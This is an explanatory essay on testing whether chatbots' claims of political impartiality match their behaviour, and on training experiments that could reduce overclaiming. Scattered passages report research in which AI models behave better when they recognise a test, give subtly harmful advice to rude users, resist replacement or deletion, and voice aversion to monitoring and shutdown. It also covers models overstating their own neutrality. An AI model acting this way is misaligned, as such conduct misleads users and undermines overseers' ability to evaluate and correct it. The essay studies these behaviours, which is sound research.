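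A model's claims of impartiality and its conduct should also be compared in the same language, since its measured politics can change with the language of the question. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares these changes with the random variation in a model's answers. Any check of neutrality needs a comparison with random variation, because a model that gives Ruth a longer answer than Carl might give her a shorter one if the test were repeated.

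### An invented example

Suppose a model says "I am neutral" in 180 of 200 self-descriptions. Researchers then give it 200 paired prompts on the same topics. It treats both sides alike in 130 pairs, favours the left in 50 and favours the right in 20.

The net slant is (50 − 20) / 200, or 15 percentage points to the left. To see whether this could be luck, we look at the 70 unequal pairs. If the model were equally likely to favour either side, we would expect it to favour the left in about 35 of them. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves such a count, is √(70 × ½ × ½), or about 4.2. The model favoured the left in 50 pairs, which is 15 more than expected, or about 3.6 standard deviations. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

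The model's claim to be neutral, which appeared in 90% of its self-descriptions, is therefore too strong. The other 20 self-descriptions may still be true if they describe it only as trying to be balanced. The model could also accurately describe itself as treating the two sides alike about two-thirds of the time and usually favouring the left otherwise.

If the unequal pairs had split 38 to 32, the net slant would be 3 points and could easily be luck. But the model would still treat the sides differently in 35% of pairs, and the near-even split wouldn't help a user who got one of the worse answers. With enough pairs, even a trivial slant will be distinguishable from chance. In 20,000 pairs with the same share of unequal ones, a net slant of 1 point would be 2.4 standard deviations from an even split. The researchers therefore need to set a threshold for the size of the slant as well as test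 whether it could be luck.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs were ten rewordings each of 20 questions, they would be much weaker evidence, because an oddity in how the model answers one question could be counted ten times.

### What the developers' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests that cover the third step. Neither test scores whether a model's statements about its own neutrality are true.

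OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On family life, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the angry conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into thinking children are a curse. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

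- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

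The third kind of bias is the one most closely related to how a model describes itself. The grader marks a model down for telling Ruth "I think the levy is fair", but doesn't check whether "I have no political views" is true.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates the rate among political ones. If one response in 20 were political, that rate could be as high as 0.2%, which would still be low. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the grader, which is the same one as before. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, still referred readers to the 2025 evaluation and gave no scores for newer models.

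Anthropic's test is closer to the paired prompts in the invented example. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay on each side of a question, or a funny story arguing for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

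Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on equal helpfulness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may have affected the results.

Anthropic has kept using the test, and *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate was 2.1%, down from 5.1%. Anthropic says the improvement came mainly from humorous stories and requests to convince the user of a position.

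These scores don't show which side gets the better answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the grader can choose the first answer, the second, or "similarly helpful", and the headline figure is the share of pairs graded "similarly helpful". The model in the invented example would score 65% whether its unequal pairs split 50 to 20 or 35 to 35. A high score still limits the possible slant. At 94.9%, about 69 of the 1,350 pairs are unequal, so the net slant can't exceed about 5 points, and at 98.3% the limit is 1.7. Since the prompts and grading instructions are public, outsiders could rerun the test and count how often each side gets the better answer.

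A model with a strong political preference could also score highly on this test, because many of the requests ask it to argue for an assigned position. It could write equally good essays for and against the levy but side with Ruth whenever somebody asks for its advice.

The test would also not detect a model that overstates its neutrality. If a model said "I have no values" in both answers of a pair, the answers would still be equally helpful. Researchers could reuse Anthropic's pairs to check impartiality, but they would have to collect the model's claims about itself separately.

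Outside tests don't always show whether a model is impartial. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". An answer could fail just for relying on a poor source, so the figure doesn't show how many answers were biased.

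*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) comes closest to a full comparison. It found signs that models treat their default position as centrist, although their answers to the Political Compass put them on the libertarian left. However, a model that calls itself centrist is not necessarily claiming to be neutral.

### When the model answers "it depends"

Whether a model seems to live up to its stated values can depend on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They asked each model which of two values should generally take priority, and ranked the values by how often the model preferred them. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, and ranked the values again based on the actions it chose. The correlation between the two rankings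 measures how well they match, and a negative correlation means they tend to be opposed.

When the models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, because the ranking left out comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below.

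The apparent hypocrisy in the last result comes mostly from how the researchers handled neutral answers. Some models chose a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma, and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings, so few choices remained to compare. A model that answers "it depends" about privacy both in general and in a particular case is consistent, but this method doesn't count this as consistency.

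The result of an impartiality test may depend on whether the model is allowed to decline to choose. If researchers make it choose between two people, they may find a preference that would never appear in ordinary use. If they let it decline, it may choose too rarely for them to detect a real preference. A developer could also pick whichever version supports its claim of impartiality. The best solution is probably to run both versions and report how often the model declined in each.

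Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models their own stated rankings as instructions, to see whether their choices would then match those rankings. This rarely helped, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated values less well than before. A developer that finds an overclaim can't rely on fixing it by adding the model's stated rankings to its instructions.

### Biased judges

Most of these tests use one model to grade another, since few researchers can pay people to read thousands of answers. The grader may itself be slanted. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three models rated some control answers on a scale from left-wing (positive) to right-wing (negative). A clearly left-wing answer averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-wing one −62.3, but an answer written to be balanced averaged 15.5. By this measure, a balanced model would appear to lean left. However, the third answer may not have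 been quite balanced, since somebody had to judge that too.

The three judges came from different companies and agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias. Some of the agreement can also be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs in a sample from Anthropic's test, but they would have agreed on 82% if each had called 90% of pairs even-handed at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Anthropic describes this as moderate.

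Model judges agree only partly with people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average score from three model judges and the average rating from three people. This figure may be too low, because the researchers chose answers from the condition on which the judges agreed least. Human graders also disagree, and in an exercise similar to Anthropic's they agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

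*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, takes several precautions. Its main judge was a Claude model, and the researchers tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never graded a model from its own family. A second judge from another company rescored everything. Both judges also rescored some answers with the countries' names hidden, and two people graded 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. The main conclusions held up in each of these checks.

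The surest way to avoid a biased model judge is to have people from both sides judge the answers instead. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* did this with 208,152 human evaluations. Collecting that many for every new model would be too expensive, but a developer could use a smaller panel to check its automatic grader.

### Writing neutrality into the instructions

A judge also needs to know what to look for. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, is a good test case because xAI promoted it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government, with Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral as judges.

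The instructions used Wikipedia's policy to define a neutral text as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", avoids taking sides, separates facts from opinions, doesn't exaggerate fringe views, and keeps an even tone. Each judge then chose one of five labels, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The word "proportionally" matters because a definition that required equal approval from both sides could give a different result.

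All four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which rated 66% of Grokipedia's articles as neutral, compared with 70% of Wikipedia's. These ratings contradict the claim that Grokipedia is more neutral. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were more favourable to those from parties that support gay rights.

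The judges weren't equally strict, even with a shared definition. Given the same articles and instructions, Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek called 87% neutral. All four judges gave the same label only 24% of the time. A company could therefore make its encyclopedia look more neutral by choosing a lenient judge. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than either percentage, because a strict judge is strict with both.

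Vlahos and colleagues worried that Wikipedia's definition might favour Wikipedia, so they removed it and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. About 86% of the labels stayed the same. This is reassuring, but part of the definition remained, because the label for a neutral article still came with a description that mentioned "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone throughout. Many labels would also have matched anyway, since most of the judges call most articles neutral. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the ratings with human ones.

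Anyone checking a chatbot's claim of impartiality should publish the judge's full instructions, including the labels, and try at least one rival definition of impartiality, such as equal approval.

### False balance

Treating both sides alike is sometimes a mistake. Suppose Ruth asks for evidence that more people are using the library, Carl asks for evidence that fewer are, and the records show a clear rise. A truthful model will help Ruth more, so it will score lower on a test that rewards equal help. A developer that trains its models to do well on that test may teach them to mislead Carl.

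OpenAI and Anthropic both try to allow for cases where one side has better support. OpenAI requires balance only between "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But Anthropic's test includes requests such as "what research backs up the position that…" for both sides of a topic. If most of the research supports one side, honest answers to the two requests can't be equally strong.

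Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting the questions before the test, then scoring factual questions for accuracy and using the paired comparison for questions about values. Many political questions involve both facts and values, so people will dispute some of the sorting. Publishing the sorted list lets readers see and challenge choices that would otherwise be hidden in the judge's idea of a helpful answer.

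### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as a limit on its safety tests, and warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also looks for cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded. These tests weren't about politics, but political tests are probably easy to recognise, because few real users ask for a funny story in favour of a carbon tax.

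Published test questions can also end up in the training text of later models. A researcher could check for this by writing new pairs on the same topics and comparing the results. If a model treats both sides alike in 98% of the public pairs but only 85% of the new ones, the public score overstates its impartiality. It also helps to put the political question in the middle of an ordinary conversation, as Timoneda did, and well away from any question about the model's neutrality.

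### Refusals

A model that refuses everyone's political questions treats people alike, but that doesn't show it can discuss politics fairly. OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias, while Anthropic reports them separately. Graders can still miss evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. This was one reason the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4.

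Refusals can also be selective. Barmettler cites a study in which Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English. Testing in only one language would not have revealed this difference.

Counting refusals as equal treatment can make a model look less slanted than its answers are. In the invented example, suppose the model refused both requests in 100 of the 130 pairs it treated alike. In the 100 pairs it answered, it favoured the left 50 times, favoured the right 20 times and was even-handed 30 times. Its net slant when it answers is then 30 percentage points, twice the original figure.

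## What experiment would show that the portrayals are the cause, and what can developers do now?

Nobody appears to have trained models on text about impartial or value-free AI and then measured what the models claimed and how they behaved. But the experiment is feasible, and researchers have already developed most of the methods while studying other questions.

### A design to copy

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether text about the people who use chatbots changes how a model treats people. They took 1,625 realistic tasks, such as a researcher asking a chatbot to survey a field, and had a model write matched documents about them in four versions. The versions differed only in whether the users wanted to help others, exploit others, get ahead honestly, or just finish the task. The researchers then trained copies of an open model on each version, three times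 over.

The copies endorsed whichever account of users they had trained on. Their conduct changed too, but it didn't always match what they said. In one game, a player sends money to a stranger, who may send some back. Copies trained on accounts of exploitative users sent less than copies trained on accounts of helpful users. Yet the first group sent more than the original model did, despite scoring low for trust on a questionnaire. A study of neutrality should record claims and conduct separately, because the same documents can affect them differently.

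For neutrality, the researchers could start from about 1,600 disputes and write three versions of each:

- **Value-free AI:** an AI mediator settles the dispute and says that it only combined what people wanted.
- **Candid AI:** the AI reaches the same result, but states its assumptions and limits. It might say that it counted households and that counting dollars would reverse the verdict.
- **Human mediator:** a person settles the dispute and makes the same claim as the value-free AI.

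Researchers would write each version as both fiction and factual prose, keeping the length and the share of text about the mediator equal. That makes six sets of documents, each used to train one group of models. A seventh group would train on ordinary web text instead. The verdicts in the documents should favour each political side equally often, or the models would learn a slant. Some test questions should cover subjects absent from the documents.

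The human version tests whether it matters that the mediator is an AI. Models do learn from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of its conversations with rude users, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never did so with polite users. Models picked up more habits from characters who resembled the assistant, such as helpful and polite ones.

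A calm professional mediator closely resembles the assistant, so documents about human mediators may also make the model claim neutrality. If they do so as much as documents about AI mediators, the cause is writing about mediators in general, not portrayals of AI in particular.

A later version of the experiment could add stories like "The Evitable Conflict", which undercut the machine's claim to be neutral. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that models can adopt claims even from documents that mark them as false, so the irony in these stories may not keep a model from adopting the machine's claim.

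### Testing before and after post-training

The researchers would test all the models twice, before and after giving them the same post-training. Kumar and colleagues started from models that had already had post-training, so their results don't show whether such lessons would survive post-training.

There is reason to doubt that they would. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs from Tice and colleagues' experiment. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini was trained on each set, and a third on neither. All three then had post-training in reasoning, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples mostly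 produced similar results. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

In the conversations, the models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the third copy or better. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. Documents about mediation could likewise make fairness more prominent. Comparing documents about value-free AIs with documents about candid ones is therefore more informative than comparing either set with ordinary text, because both sets discuss fairness equally.

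*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that post-training can amplify an imbalance of opinion in the data, and that some forms of it make an existing preference hard to remove. If the shared post-training data leaned left, every model might become more slanted, and a claim that was accurate before post-training would be too strong afterwards. The researchers should check the data for political balance before post-training.

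### What each hypothesis predicts

The main comparison is between models trained on value-free AI and models trained on ordinary text:

| If the portrayals are | Neutrality claims | Conduct | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Stronger or more common | No fairer | Rises |
| Helpful | Stronger or more common | Fairer | Depends on which changes more |
| Irrelevant | No change | No change | No change |

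If portrayals matter, the candid documents should lead models to make more modest claims. If the reasons in those documents matter as much as they did in Anthropic's experiments, they should also improve conduct more than the value-free documents do. An effect that disappears after post-training would mean that the portrayals influence models in the laboratory but not the chatbots people use.

The money game somewhat supports the harmful prediction, since those models' reports about trust were a poor guide to their behaviour. Another experiment gives some evidence against it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (its internal numbers) or its goal. The statements expressed no wishes or values. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage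 points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them. Of the 75 comparisons of this kind, 72 moved in the expected direction.

Describing what a model is can therefore be enough to change its choices, so the statement "I am impartial" might make a model somewhat more impartial. But these were choices in imagined scenarios, not real disputes.

### How many prompts, and how many models?

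Suppose 30% of the ordinary model's self-descriptions overclaim neutrality, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of prompts each model needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353.

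About 350 independent prompts per model would therefore be enough. Detecting a rise to only 35% would take nearly 1,400.

But these prompts only show that two particular models differ. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same text can also differ. Suppose the overclaiming rates of such models have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A gap of 10 points or more would arise by chance about one time in six, even with unlimited prompts.

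Under the same assumption, the researchers would need about six training runs for each set of documents, with 350 prompts per run. With only three runs, they would miss a real rise of 10 points more than half the time. The true variation could be larger or smaller, so they should measure it with a few runs on ordinary text before deciding how many runs to use.

Seven groups of six make 42 runs. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to train each model from scratch, so 42 runs would take 840,000 hours. Adding the documents at the end takes far less time. In one version of their experiment, they added them in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic documents. If training time is proportional to the amount of text, that stage takes about 36 hours. Post-training on the scale they used would add roughly 150 more. All 42 runs would then take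 about 8,000 hours, less than half the time needed to train one model from scratch.

The cheaper runs would all start from the same pretrained model, so their results might depend on that model's peculiarities. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their experiments on a second model. Most of the main results held, but some details of the money game results did not.

### From "can" to "does"

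If training on documents that portray AI as value-free increased overclaiming, this would show that such portrayals can cause it. The portrayals already in training data might still be too rare to matter. Kumar and colleagues varied the proportion of documents that portrayed users as exploitative. When these documents made up 1% of the training text, models endorsed that view of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. A study of neutrality should also test proportions much smaller than 1%.

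However, the amount of text may matter more than its proportion. If neutral-mediator portrayals made up only 0.01% of a collection of 550 billion tokens, that would still be 55 million tokens, several times as much as the smaller set of stories that changed Claude's behaviour. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to influence a model however large the rest of the collection is.

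The most direct test would be to remove the real portrayals from a public training collection and train new models on what remains. As a control, researchers would train other models on the same collection, but instead remove an equal amount of text about AIs doing other jobs, such as forecasting the weather. If only the first removal reduced overclaiming, the existing portrayals would be a cause. Six runs on each side would take about 240,000 chip-hours, so the test makes sense only if the experiment that needs less computing finds an effect.

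Developers don't need to wait for either experiment, because filtering is the only main remedy that depends on the portrayals being a cause. A model can learn to describe itself accurately even if it learned to overclaim from its raters or from old chatbot transcripts.

### Filtering out the portrayals

The evidence for filtering comes from models that Tice and colleagues trained without text about AI. Before post-training, those models chose the misaligned option less often, but the improvement was less than half that from adding good examples. Filtering had little effect on ability. The average score on seven general tests was 48% with filtering and 49% without.

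The main drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model. A filter would also have trouble telling a claim of neutrality from a criticism of one. A filter that removed every document about incorruptible AI ministers would remove the reports on Diella's developers along with the press releases. The old chatbot disclaimers would remain unless the developer removed those too. Until somebody shows that the portrayals affect model behaviour, filtering is probably the worst use of a developer's effort.

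### Adding stories about candid mediators

Adding text is more promising. Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, and *Story Imprinting* shows that even a few stories can teach a specific habit. Stories could easily show a mediator who openly states the assumptions behind a verdict.

The experiment needn't be large. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a model compassion for animals using only 2,200 synthetic documents of up to 2,500 tokens each, or at most 5.5 million tokens (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026). The documents linked compassion to the assistant's identity but contained no instruction to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on equivalent example conversations, and the effect of the documents survived later training better than that of the conversations.

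Training on good examples may reduce a model's ability somewhat. The models that Tice and colleagues trained this way scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on the general tests, though with only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be chance.

A more serious objection is that stories can teach a model things their writers didn't intend. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, the narrator hinted through body language that a character disliked spreadsheets, though the character never complained and gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often. If a mediator in a story stiffens whenever an opponent of a tax speaks, a model could learn that bias even if everything the mediator says is fair. Developers should therefore test how the model behaves after adding the stories, as well as what it says about itself.

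### Teaching a model to describe its aims and slant

A developer can also train a model to say what it is trying to do and which way it is known to lean. Documents may work better than example conversations for this too. When Kutasov and colleagues taught models about Claude's constitution, documents produced better recall of the facts than chats containing the same information. They suspect that chats may teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

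A developer can't measure the finished model's slant until training is over, and more training could change that slant. It would be more practical to train the model to report the slant stated in its system prompt, and to update the prompt after each round of tests.

Teaching a model to describe itself can have side effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on claims that they were conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and an aversion to monitoring, neither of which appeared in the training text. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. Together with Hao and Ho's results, this suggests that a model trained to say "I lean left" might start to lean further left. Stating the measured slant in the prompt might carry a similar risk, so developers should test how the model behaves with that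 prompt in place.

Constant disclaimers would also make a chatbot less useful. If every answer began with a warning about bias, people would probably stop reading the warnings, and those who took them seriously might discount good advice along with bad. It is better for a chatbot to name the specific judgement it made, and only when that judgement affects the answer. For example, a sentence about counting households would have helped Ruth and Carl more than "I may be biased".

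Developers may also use disclosure as an excuse, because admitting a slant can be easier than reducing it. Telling the model to be neutral is easy too, but Lehr and colleagues found that it doesn't work against every bias.

Developers can instead train the behaviour directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model gives each answer two scores. One places the answer between a left-wing sample and a right-wing sample. The other measures whether the answer is helpful and reaches a conclusion, so that a noncommittal answer can't score well. The midpoint still depends partly on who writes the two samples.

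A developer who trains a model this way should keep the published test separate from the training questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their blackmail test improved the test result but did not improve behaviour much elsewhere. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced an equally good test result and a better result on a broader assessment. By analogy, training on hard disputes between neighbours might improve political fairness more than training on hundreds of test questions about abortion and taxes.

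### Publishing test results beside the product

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish measurements of political bias, but mostly in technical documents that few users will read. A short statement next to the chat window would reach more of them. It could give separate counts of the paired prompts on which the model treated both sides alike, favoured the left or favoured the right, along with the number of refusals and the test's language, date and model version.

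Once a developer had run the test, displaying the result would take almost no work, but running it properly would take more because each new version and each major language needs its own result.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a label like this changes how much people rely on a chatbot's advice. It could backfire, because many users would take "98% even-handed" as proof that the model is neutral, although a model can get that score and still favour one side when it gives advice. The developer would then be claiming more than the score shows. Developers can reduce this risk by reporting the counts for each side or by letting an outside group choose the questions.
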